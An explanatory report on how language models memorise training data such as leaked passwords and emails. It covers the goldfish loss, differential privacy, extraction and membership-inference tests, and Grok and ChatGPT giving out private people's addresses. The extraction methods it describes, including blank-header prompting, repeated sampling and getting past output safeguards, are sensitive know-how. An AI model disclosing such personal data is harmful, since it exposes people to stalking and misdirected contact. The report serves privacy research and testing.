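Looser matching catches more copies but can also remove items that only look alike. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which adds images and audio to the earlier models, shrank most images to 32 by 32 pixels before comparing them. Different documents with the same layout can look identical at that size, so the method removed useful pages, and the team stopped using it on later document datasets. Scanned passports and bank statements would presumably pose the same problem, since they also share a layout.

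Developers sometimes undo part of the benefit of deduplication by repeating their best sources on purpose. The Apertus team used its highest-rated code twice in the last stage of training. If a repeated source contains a secret, the model trains on that secret more times than it appears in the deduplicated files.

### Training that skips some tokens

The goldfish loss is a training method that leaves some tokens out of the model's lessons. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, skip about one token in every *k*. The model still reads the skipped tokens as context for later ones, but it isn't trained to predict them. The loss for a passage of *L* tokens is:

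loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ × log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1 to L

Here Gᵢ is 0 if the software skips token xᵢ and 1 if it doesn't, and |G| is the number of tokens it keeps. When the trained model is generating the passage, it has to guess each skipped token, and one wrong guess usually makes the output diverge from the original text.

The software must skip the same tokens every time a passage appears, or the model will eventually learn all of them from different copies. It therefore uses a hash of the tokens just before each token to decide whether to skip it, so the same preceding words always give the same decision.

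In a deliberately extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained a model 100 times on 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorised 84 of them word for word with ordinary training and none with the goldfish loss (*k* = 4). *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that with half the tokens skipped, models of 70 billion and 405 billion parameters copied the training text exactly about as often as text they had not been trained on in the experiment. The larger model still copied slightly more than before, probably because it had already memorised some of the text in its original training.

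Skipping far fewer tokens can also work on long passages. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested goldfish models that skipped only 2% of tokens. After 128 exposures, an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters scored above 0.95 on most passages, on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect copy, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4. The Apertus team used the same 2% setting and planted passages from old books in its training data up to 128 times. On average, the finished models reproduced them no better than passages they had never seen.

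Skipping tokens during training protects short secrets much less than long passages. Hans and colleagues give an example in which a model has a 99.9% chance of getting each memorised token right and a 95% chance of guessing each skipped one. Skipping a third of the tokens cuts the chance of reciting 256 tokens perfectly from 77% to about 1%, but for 16 tokens the chance falls only from 98% to 75%.

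A random code is harder to guess than ordinary prose, so skipping one of its tokens gives more protection than this example suggests. But if the software skips 2% of tokens, the chance that it skips none of the four digits in a door code is 0.98⁴, or about 92%. Even if it skips one digit, an attacker who gets the other three from the model has only ten codes to try.

Small changes in formatting can also defeat the hash. The Apertus team tested 10,672 book passages and found 22 that a model could still largely reproduce. All came from famous works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution, which also appeared many times elsewhere in the crawl. A different line break was enough to change which tokens the software skipped, so the model could learn tokens from one copy that were skipped in another. Whether Apertus skips a token depends on the 50 tokens before it. In a breach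 dump, those tokens often belong to other people's records, so sorting the list differently would change which parts of a password the software skips.

### Differential privacy

The defences so far have no guaranteed limit on what a model might reveal. Differential privacy does. Suppose D and D′ are two training sets that are identical except that one contains a particular record and the other doesn't. M is the training method, which includes some randomness, and S is any set of possible resulting models, such as all those that would reveal Maria's door code. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of training sets and every S:

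P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome, and a smaller value means stronger privacy. Delta (δ) is an extra allowance beyond that limit, which developers set close to zero.

With an epsilon of 2, the multiplier is e², or about 7.4. If a model trained without Maria's record had a one in a million chance of producing her code, training with it could raise the chance to at most 7.4 in a million, plus delta. That is strong protection for something hard to guess, but weaker for the answer to a yes-or-no question. If an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Maria's record was in the training data, seeing the model could raise that to about 88%, which might matter a great deal if the record came from Ashley Madison.

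The training software works out how each record would change the model's parameters and shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size. It then sums the changes for a large batch of records and adds random noise to the total. The size limit prevents any single record from having much influence, and the noise hides the influence that remains.

The guarantee covers one record, not one secret. If a secret appears in several records, the limits multiply. With an epsilon of 2 for each record, and ignoring delta, the guarantee for an outcome that would otherwise have a one in a million chance becomes:

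| Records containing the secret | Largest possible multiplier | Highest chance the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million |
| 2 | 55 | 55 in a million |
| 3 | 403 | 403 in a million |
| 5 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 485 million | No useful limit |

This is a serious weakness for a data dump that people have reposted across the web. The WalkScore key appeared 57,029 times, far more than the guarantee could cover. However, the table shows the worst case, and a real model may leak much less.

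### VaultGemma and the cost of privacy

Google used differential privacy throughout the initial training of VaultGemma, an open model with one billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a privacy guarantee with an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and repeated sequences count as separate records. Google sampled some documents up to seven times, so a secret in one document could appear in seven records.

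Google tested a Gemma model trained with differential privacy for memorisation, using about a million samples from its training data. It gave the model 50 tokens from each sample and compared the model's continuation with the next 50. It found no exact or close copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorised some text.

The cost was a much less capable model. These are its scores on three standard tests, next to those of Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019:

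| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google said VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that it also hallucinates more. They had models write encyclopedia articles and checked the claims. On scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although the articles used to check the claims were all written after GPT-2's release.

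Ramesh and colleagues think the noise spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. In another experiment, they trained GPT-2 on made-up facts. With an epsilon of 13 or less, it learned none of them, even those it saw 900 times. This suggests differential privacy can protect a repeated secret in practice even when the formal guarantee is useless. But it also stops the model from learning facts people want it to know. A model that invents an answer about a real person can also harm that person.

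Some developers use differential privacy only for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. This takes less compute than using it throughout training, but it protects only the fine-tuning data. If the original model memorised a leaked file, private fine-tuning doesn't remove it.

### Which measures suit which dump

If a developer knows that a particular dump is circulating, the best way to keep it out of the training data is to search the crawl for it directly. The developer can hash each line and compare it with hashes of the known passwords, which avoids keeping a readable copy of the dump. A single match is weak evidence, because many people use ordinary words as passwords. If one page has several hundred matches, it almost certainly contains a copy of the dump, and the developer should delete the page.

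Researchers who deliberately train on a known dump can use differential privacy more effectively than the developer of a general model. They can find all of one person's entries, keep only one, and then delete the usernames, so the guarantee for each record covers each person. A password habit shared by thousands of people can still influence the model, but one person's unusual password has very little effect. Differential privacy still reduces accuracy, but a password model doesn't need to learn facts about the world.

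A developer who doesn't know that a crawl contains a leaked dump has to combine weaker measures. Blocklists and deduplication need little enough computation to run on the whole dataset. Pattern matching works well for keys with a fixed format, and page layout is often the best clue to a list of passwords. The goldfish loss is more useful for books and long private messages than for passwords. None of these would reliably catch one stolen medical message pasted into an ordinary blog post. Differential privacy would limit what the model could reveal about that message, but few developers of general chatbots are likely to accept the loss of capability.

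## Testing what the model has memorised

Most models come without any guarantee about what they retained, so someone has to test them. A test may show that a model can complete a leaked record when given the beginning, but that doesn't mean someone who doesn't already have the record could extract it. Other tests only estimate whether the record was in the training set.

### Finishing a record from its own beginning

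In the most common test, the tester gives the model the beginning of a training passage (the prefix) and checks whether the model continues with exactly the text that followed. The software usually picks the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding), so the same prefix always produces the same output.

Subramani and colleagues used this test on personal data they had found in the Pile. They gave six open Pythia models, all trained on the Pile, up to 80 tokens of the text before each of 483 hand-checked email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, repeated 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, repeated 2.7%. The largest model repeated almost 20% of the email addresses but only 3% to 5% of the phone numbers.

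These conditions favour extraction, and someone who knows the 80 tokens before an address probably has the document already. Subramani and colleagues also didn't run the same test on addresses the models had never seen, so some of the 13.6% may be good guesses rather than memorised addresses. An address that combines a person's name with her employer's is easy to predict if the preceding text gives both.

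Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how much guessing can inflate such results. They tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with a public training set, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that set and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after the training data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 10. It did so for 7.54% of the passages it had trained on and about 1.8% of those it had not, so guessing could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation. When they required 50 matching tokens, the figures fell to 0.74% and at most 0.04%.

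They conclude that a tester should always run the same procedure on text of the same kind that the model was not trained on, and count a result as memorisation only if it beats the result on that text.

### Getting data out without the original text

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and others extracted names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2 using only ordinary queries, as *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) recounts. In 2023 Milad Nasr and others extracted training text from commercial systems by getting around their safeguards, according to Luo, Yu and colleagues in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Those studies showed that extraction was possible, and more recent ones measure how often it works.

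Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, prompted seven older open models with an email header whose sender, recipient and subject lines were blank. All seven had trained on the Pile, which includes the Enron emails. The researchers sent each model 5,000 of these prompts per run and checked every email address it produced against 86,689 addresses from the Enron part of the training data. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, produced an average of 374 real addresses per run. Prompts made from the first words of real Enron emails raised this only slightly, to 413, so an attacker needed to know almost nothing about the data.

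Repetition made a large difference here too. Across all the runs, including those with other prompts, the models produced 3 of the 1,806 addresses that appeared once in the training data and 1,191 of the 4,422 that appeared at least 50 times. The rate barely changed up to 13 appearances, then climbed steeply.

The model may have guessed some of the 374 addresses, since many Enron addresses consist of a first name, a dot and a surname. Makhlouf and colleagues count them because the model reveals a real person's contact details whether it memorised or guessed them. Guessing alone would not easily explain why the model produced the frequent addresses so much more often than the rare ones.

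### Trying many times

A chatbot normally picks at random among the more probable tokens, so the same question can produce a different answer each time. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore measures how likely a secret is to appear at least once in many attempts. If the model produces it with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then:

chance of at least one hit in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

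| Chance on one attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

If a model has probability *p* of producing a secret on each attempt, an attacker needs about 3/*p* attempts for a 95% chance of extracting it. A tester who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate *p* without making those attempts, by multiplying the probabilities of the secret's tokens.

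Cooper and colleagues used this calculation to distinguish what a model has memorised from what an attacker could realistically extract. They compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B gave to passages from *The Da Vinci Code* with those it gave to a newer book by the same author, published after the model's training data ended. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But an attacker with 100,000 attempts per passage could extract only 12.3% of the book word for word with 95% certainty. The least probable of the memorised passages would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to extract.

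Repeated attempts can also give false alarms for short secrets. A model that has never seen Maria's door code will still produce 4417 about once in 10,000 random tries, so it has a 63% chance of producing the code at least once in that many tries. This wouldn't help an attacker, because the output would also contain thousands of wrong codes. The tester should compare how often the model produces the true code with how often it produces other codes.

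### Planting secrets and measuring exposure

A developer can make this comparison precise by planting invented secrets, known as canaries, in the training data. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news and trained a small model on it. They then ranked all one billion possible nine-digit numbers by how probable the model made each one in that sentence. They call the resulting measure exposure:

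exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

With a billion candidates, the first term is about 29.9. The planted number ranked first, and log₂(1) is 0, so its exposure was 29.9, the highest possible. If it had ranked 1,000th, its exposure would have been about 19.9. Jagielski (2023) explains in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* that a number the model hasn't memorised should rank near the middle on average, which gives an exposure of about 1. Each additional point of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs.

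Ranking a billion candidates is slow, so testers often compare the secret with a random sample of them. With a sample of 10,000, the highest possible exposure is about 13.3. A score that high shows strong memorisation, but the secret could still rank either first or several thousandth among the full billion.

*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) points out that exposure is based on a rank and isn't the probability that a secret will leak. In the experiment with the nine-digit number, the planted number began with 2, but the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, so greedy decoding would have missed it. But the model gave the whole sentence a probability of about 1 in 25,000, so someone who typed the opening words and sampled the ending 76,000 times would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing the number. The planted number was also about 15 times as likely as the next candidate,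 which would have helped it stand out.

Exposure is most useful for choosing a training method. Google planted random phrases up to 10,000 times in the training data of Smart Compose, an email autocomplete tool trained on millions of users' messages. Exposure was negligible for the rarest phrases and reached only about 10 for those planted 10,000 times among more than a billion sequences. But in a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, four copies of a planted number were enough for the model to memorise it completely.

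Canaries have to be planted before training ends, but a tester can rank a real secret in a finished model in the same way if the secret is random, such as an access key. The test works less well for passwords that people choose, because a password such as "maria1987" would outrank most random strings even in a model that was never trained on it.

### Judging whether a record was in the training set

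Membership inference tries to determine whether a model trained on a record, even if the model never repeats it. Models usually give higher probabilities to text they trained on, and the simplest method uses this tendency. Researchers often report the chance that a method gives a random training record a higher score than a random unseen one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

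*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 detection methods on the OLMo 2 models, and the best scored only 0.68. Scores changed by up to 0.42 when the training texts and the unseen texts also differed in other ways, so a method can seem to detect training data when it is really detecting something else, such as a difference in subject or date.

One record has very little effect on a model that trains on trillions of tokens. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) explains that it can also be unclear what counts as being in the training set, because an unseen text may overlap heavily with one the model trained on.

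A model can do well on one privacy test and badly on another. Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *The Model's Language Matters*, further trained small models on medical sentences in English, Spanish, French and Italian. Membership inference was correct 50% to 59% of the time, and worked best in English. But five-word prompts extracted the least text from the English model and the most from the Italian one. The two tests used different kinds of model, and each language had its own model, so the results are weak evidence about the languages themselves.

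Membership inference alone is too weak to support an accusation that a company trained on a particular dump. If the model reproduces word for word a long private message that appears only in that dump, that is much better evidence.

### Asking in another language

Testers usually prompt a model in the language of the leaked text, but Nazare, Profico and colleagues tried other languages in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026). They took English passages that preceded 4,695 email addresses, 9,005 Twitter handles and 3,000 phone numbers in a part of the Pile. They translated the passages into French, Italian, Spanish and German and tested seven open models. To check that the models hadn't trained on the translations, they searched the web for 200 translated passages for each type of data and found no matches.

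| Model and type of data | Correct from English prompts | Correct from French prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Twitter handles | 548 | 492 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, email addresses | 328 | 210 |
| GPT-J 6B, email addresses | 726 | 121 |
| GPT-J 6B, phone numbers | 495 | 18 |

Translating the prompts reduced correct answers much less for Llama and Qwen, which had trained on many languages, than for GPT-J, which had trained mainly on English. Paraphrasing the prompts in English had a larger effect on the multilingual models than translation did. They gave only a quarter to a third as many correct handles and email addresses as with the original wording.

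Nazare and colleagues conclude that a model can store what it learned in English in a form that prompts in other languages can retrieve. Qwen2.5 7B still produced 54 of the phone numbers from French prompts, which partly supports this. But translation leaves names, usernames and web addresses unchanged, and the models may have guessed some answers from those clues, particularly Twitter handles, which often resemble a person's name. The study had no comparison group of unseen personal data to test for this.

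### How much leakage comes from clues in the prompt

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that much reported leakage is guesswork of this kind. They tested three multilingual models with up to 13 billion parameters on email addresses and phone numbers from their public training data, in 32 languages. For each item, they measured how much of the answer was already in the prompt:

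overlap = length of the longest string shared by the answer and the prompt ÷ length of the answer

For example, if a web page gives an office's phone number just before its fax number, and the two differ only in the last of ten digits, the overlap is 0.9. A model can get the fax number right by copying the phone number and changing one digit.

Given the 100 tokens before each item, the largest model correctly completed 527 email addresses (1.08% of those tested) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%). The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong, while for phone numbers the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When the researchers counted only items with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell to almost zero in every language. The models could complete personal data they had never trained on if the prompt contained strong enough clues.

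The researchers then gave the models a person's name without the original text. About 80% of the email addresses the models got right were at common public domains, especially Gmail, and closely matched the person's name. Membership inference scored between 0.50 and 0.60.

Some apparent leakage remained when the prompts contained no clues. Asked for lists of personal contact details, the largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers. Luo, Chen and colleagues call this negligible because it was about 0.3% of what the model generated, and many of the results were generic, such as addresses beginning with "info@". Chance may also explain many of the phone numbers, since the training data contains so many that an invented one will sometimes match. To test this, the researchers would have to check how many random numbers in the same format also match.

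Other experiments with a comparison group do find memorised personal data. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) describes a test on an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, which fills in blanks instead of writing from left to right. The model had been further trained on Enron emails. Given the preceding text, it recovered 1.95% of the email addresses in its training emails but only 0.12% of those in unseen ones. With the most effective type of prompt, the figures were 6.33% and 0.11%. Luo, Yu and colleagues, whose lead author also led the study of clues, found that ordinary language models leak substantially more personal data than diffusion models.

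Luo, Chen and colleagues make a good case that earlier studies exaggerated the memorisation of email addresses, but they don't show that models memorise no personal data. Their filter may remove some memorised addresses, because a model can memorise an address that is also easy to guess. Their models are also fairly small, and nobody has applied the same filter to the 483 items that Subramani and colleagues tested. The dispute matters less for random secrets such as access keys, which nobody can guess from a person's name.

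### Mistakes in reading the results

Testers often count invented data as leaks. In one experiment by Makhlouf and colleagues, GPT-Neo 1.3B produced an average of 1,632 different email-like strings per run, but only 27 were among the Enron addresses in its training data. The true number of leaks may be somewhat higher, because the researchers could not recognise real addresses from other sources. Even so, a screenshot of a chatbot giving a plausible address is weak evidence of a leak until someone has checked the address.

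A correct answer may also come from a web search, an uploaded file or earlier messages in the conversation. A chatbot that searches leaked files, as Hudson Rock's may do, could quote them perfectly without having memorised them. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) told the model "Do not search the Internet". Turning the search tool off is safer, because a model may ignore an instruction.

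If a test fails to extract a record, the record may still have been in the training data, and the model may still have memorised it. A different prompt, more attempts or a less strict match might have revealed it. Filters can also hide memorised text. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* describes a 2022 experiment in which a filter blocked every exact copy of the training text, but the model still produced memorised information when researchers asked for it in a slightly different style. A test for exact copies alone would have missed this information.

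### How far the results apply to commercial models

Most of the models in these experiments are small, old or both, because researchers need to know what a model trained on before they can check its answers. The exact percentages are unlikely to apply to current commercial models. The Pile contains several copies of the Enron emails, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). It is also much smaller than the training sets of recent models, and a dump that appears once among many trillions of tokens would probably be memorised less well. But commercial models also tend to be much larger, and in the Pythia family, the model with 1.4 billion parameters produced about 40 times as many real Enron addresses from blank headers as the one with 160 million.

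The general patterns are more likely to carry over, especially the effects of repetition and model size. There is also direct evidence of memorisation in commercial models. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting long, nearly exact passages from them and, in a few cases, whole books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers mostly chose books that an open model was already known to have memorised heavily, so their results can't be used to estimate how much a commercial model would retain from an obscure breach dump.

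Commercial models are harder to test because companies rarely disclose their training data and may not show token probabilities. Companies can also filter outputs or train a model to refuse requests for personal data. A test of the public product therefore measures the model and its safeguards together, and the result could change if the company changed the safeguards.

### A test plan for a suspected dump

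Suppose the operator of a support forum believes that a company trained its chatbot on the forum's stolen database. The operator is well placed to test this because it already has the original records and doesn't need to download the stolen copy.

1. **Ask for a search of the training data.** The company can look for the forum's text directly, which is more reliable than any test of the model. The remaining steps are for when it refuses or no longer has the data.
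2. **Choose records that exist only in the dump.** The operator could select 1,000 private messages of at least 100 tokens, written before the theft, and remove any that quote public text. Public posts won't do, because the company could have crawled them lawfully.
3. **Choose a comparison group.** Private messages written after the theft are a natural choice, provided they have never leaked. They should match the first group in length and subject. Quoted text has to come out of this group too. Researchers who needed unseen emails to compare with Enron's had to discard many that contained news articles, which were probably in web crawls.
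4. **Remove clues.** The operator should exclude messages whose endings are largely predictable from their beginnings, such as those that repeat a name or a standard signature.
5. **Protect the members.** Each prompt sends part of a private message to the company, so the operator should use messages from members who have agreed. It should send only the first 50 tokens and keep the rest for checking. Rewriting the messages to hide identities would make the test less sensitive.
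6. **Isolate the model.** The operator turns off web search, file lookup and memory of earlier chats, and records the model's version and settings.
7. **Run the same prompts on both groups.** It could start with greedy decoding if the company offers it, then make 100 random attempts per message and check for near matches as well as exact ones. If the company shows token probabilities, software such as that described in *PrivacyGuard* (2025) can calculate the effect of repeated attempts. Blank templates in the format of the forum's database would show whether a stranger could extract anything.
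8. **Set the threshold in advance.** A stolen message might count as memorised only if it scores higher than every message in the comparison group. With 999 comparison messages, this limits the false alarm rate to 1 in 1,000, as long as the two groups are truly alike.

With 1,000 stolen messages, the operator should expect about one false alarm even if the company never used the dump. One message barely above the threshold is therefore weak evidence, while 20 such messages would be hard to explain by chance. If the model reproduced 50 unpredictable tokens exactly, even once, that would be strong evidence that the text had reached the model. It would not show whether the company used the dump deliberately or picked up a copy in a web crawl.

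If the test finds nothing, the operator can calculate how much it might have missed. If 0.3% of such messages were extractable by this method, a random sample of 1,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Finding none therefore suggests that the share is below about 0.3%. In a database of 210,000 similar messages, up to 630 could still be extractable, and a better method might extract more.

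## How a deployed model should answer requests for personal secrets

A chatbot can give out a phone number that its model memorised, one it found in a live web search, or one it invented that happens to belong to somebody. The person who gets the calls can't tell these apart. The chatbot's operator has to set rules that work for all three cases, usually without knowing who is asking or why.

### What chatbots have given out

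In December 2025 the technology site Futurism tested the free web version of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Harrison Dupré's article *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* reports that the testers entered the names of 33 people who were not public figures, with prompts as short as a name and the word "address". Grok returned a current home address for ten of them, an old home address for seven and a work address for four. In about a dozen cases it gave details of the wrong people, often as a list of people with similar names. It flatly refused only once. It also frequently added phone numbers, email addresses and relatives' names and addresses without being asked.

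Futurism chose the names, so the test doesn't measure how often Grok would find a random person's home. But the ten correct addresses show that a stalker could have used Grok. The wrong answers are dangerous too, since they could send a stalker to a stranger's door. The OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) classifies the disclosures as an AI incident, meaning harm that has already happened, rather than as a hazard.

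ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined similar requests from Futurism. Five months later a journalist at Gizmodo asked five chatbots for his own phone number, and the results were quite different. Novak (2026), in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, found that ChatGPT was the only one to give a number he had really used:

| Chatbot | Futurism, 33 private people, December 2025 | Novak, himself, May 2026 |
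|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Declined | Gave his old phone number and old address |
| Grok | Gave ten current home addresses | Refused, even when he called it a matter of life and death |
| Claude | Declined | Refused, even when he said he had once had the number |
| Gemini | Declined | Refused, but gave email addresses he had published |
| Perplexity | Not mentioned | Refused, but gave his username on Signal, a messaging app |

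The tests used different people and prompts, and Novak's covered only one person, so they don't show that Grok improved or that ChatGPT got worse. But they suggest that a model that refuses one month may not refuse the next.

Novak also asked the chatbots who owned a number that he gives out freely. Gemini named him, although it would not give his number when he supplied his name. The other chatbots would not name him. A rule that covers only requests for a person's number is easy to get around, because someone who already has a number may want to know whose it is.

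Novak was responding to Eileen Guo's MIT Technology Review article about people who had received many misdirected calls. One, a software developer in Israel, started getting customer service calls because Gemini was giving out his number. Guo's article also covered ongoing research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva on how people can use chatbots to find personal information, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026).

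A similar case came to light in Spain in November. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no*, describes how Fernando, a 39-year-old engineer, received at least eight messages or calls between August and October. An angry customer of an online pharmacy wanted a refund, and other people asked about a used mountain bike, a delivery of mangoes and a car wash. When he could trace how they had got his number, it had usually come from Google's Gemini Flash, and once from ChatGPT. One woman had sent him her name, her photograph and details of the gynaecological treatment she wanted, so the chatbot had exposed her secret as well as his by giving out the wrong number.

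### Memory, search or invention

Novak thinks ChatGPT got his details from a PDF of a records request he sent to a US government agency in 2016. If so, it probably found them by searching the web, although the file could also have been in its training data. Grok's answers to Futurism also look like search results. Harrison Dupré compares them to the contents of people-search databases, which collect addresses and other records from across the internet. Grok seemed to match this information with social media profiles, workplace websites and school records. She did not have access to Grok's internal records, so she could only infer where the answers came from.

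Fernando's case is harder to explain. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) summarises the competing theories. Fernando has had the number since 2021 and suspects a business used it before him. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thinks it may have appeared on commercial pages that ended up in training data. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, thinks the models may have invented it, because the digits they produce aren't perfectly random and some sequences may be more likely than others. Google also suggested it was a hallucination. A search for the number returned nothing.

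The chatbots are very unlikely to have produced this number by pure chance. Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits, and there are 100 million possible numbers beginning with 6 alone. If every number were equally likely, chatbots could invent ten million of them and a given person would get only 0.1 wrong calls on average. Either the number was in the training data, or the models are strongly biased towards producing it. Two companies' models gave the same number, which is weak evidence of a shared source such as an old business listing, but ChatGPT is known to have given it only once. The empty search result doesn't rule out a listing, since the page may have disappeared after a crawler copied it.

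The company's options depend on where the chatbot got the information. If the chatbot found an address by searching, the company can exclude people-search sites from the results or stop the chatbot from repeating addresses it finds there. If the model memorised the address, the company has to filter the output or change the model. If the model invented a number, there is no record to delete, and the practical solution is to stop the chatbot from giving out phone numbers from memory. It could then give a pharmacy's number only when it has just found the number on a page it can link to. That rule would have protected Fernando whichever theory is right, unless a current page listed his number.

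### What developers have told their models to do

OpenAI publishes its rules for models in the Model Spec. Under the first version, from May 2024, the assistant should not give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it was available somewhere online. The assistant could give a public official's office phone number but not their personal one. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to this rule in the four updates from September 2025 to August 2026, although they refer to smaller edits without listing them.

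By that standard, ChatGPT should not have given Novak's address to someone who simply asked for it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a public framework for how the company's models should behave. It adds that the Spec is partly a target and "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today". OpenAI has also released tests that measure how closely its models follow the Spec, which it says will make their behaviour easier for outsiders to study and criticise.

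A separate part of the Spec covers confidential material that a developer or user gives the model. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) made this a root-level rule, which neither developers nor users can override. The assistant should treat unlabelled material as confidential when in doubt, and should not reveal it in paraphrase or any other form that would let someone reconstruct it. Much of the rule's reasoning also applies to strangers' secrets that a model memorised in training, although the rule was not written for them.

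The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on judgement. It lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the many values Claude should weigh, as well as access to information. It is much stricter about honesty, and says Claude should basically never lie, though it may decline to answer.

xAI and Google have published rules that bear mainly on users. According to Harrison Dupré, xAI's terms of service prohibit using Grok to violate a person's privacy. Grok's model card, a document describing the system and its safeguards, mentions filters that reject "classes of harmful requests", but requests for personal information were not on the list. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, as revised in December 2024, bars people from using personal data without legally required consent and from tracking others without their consent. A rule like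 this lets a company suspend a stalker's account, but only after the chatbot has given the stalker an address. Futurism's results suggest that a ban in the terms of service does little unless the company also trains the model to refuse.

### Which details should count as private

The simplest policy is to refuse every request for a private detail. This is easy to test, and users can't get around it with a sympathetic story. But someone has to define "private detail", and the definition will miss things. Perplexity hid Novak's email address and phone number but gave his Signal username, which would let a stranger contact him just as well. A blanket refusal would also stop people from finding a clinic's phone number or asking how to contact their mayor.

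Others would let a model repeat any public information. Novak recalls that every home in American cities used to receive a book listing nearly everyone's phone number and address, and nobody thought it strange. Harrison Dupré notes that people-search databases generally don't break US federal privacy law. On this view, Grok only gave users information they could have found themselves.

But the difficulty of finding personal information protects people. The databases are cluttered, and anyone using one has to work out which of several people with the same name is the right one. Grok did this in seconds and added the names of the person's children. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) therefore urges chatbot companies not to enable doxxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them) with information from data brokers, the companies that collect and sell personal records. The argument that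 the information is already public is even weaker for stolen data. It would allow a chatbot to name members of Ashley Madison, since anyone could download the leaked data.

A better test comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who introduced the idea of contextual integrity in 2004. She argues that privacy means information flowing in a way that fits the setting it came from, rather than staying hidden. To describe a flow, we need to know five things:

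- whom the information is about
- who sends it
- who receives it
- what kind of information it is
- the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence or by legal duty

A patient tells a doctor about a seizure in confidence, and the doctor tells a specialist who will treat the patient. Both disclosures are normal. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, the information and its subject are the same, but the recipient and the terms of disclosure have changed, and the patient has good reason to object.

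ChatGPT's answer to Novak fails the same test. He put his address on a form so that a government agency could reply to him, and the agency's copy became public so that people could see how the agency handled requests. Neither purpose involved helping a stranger find his home. The test also supports David Dittrich's view that stolen data stays private after someone posts it publicly, because members of a hacked forum agreed to give their data only to the forum.

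Contextual integrity has two weaknesses when applied to chatbots. First, people disagree about what is normal, and norms change, as the history of the phone book shows. Second, the test depends on who receives the information, and a chatbot usually can't identify that person. An address that is fine to give a cousin may be dangerous to give an ex-husband, and both can type the same request.

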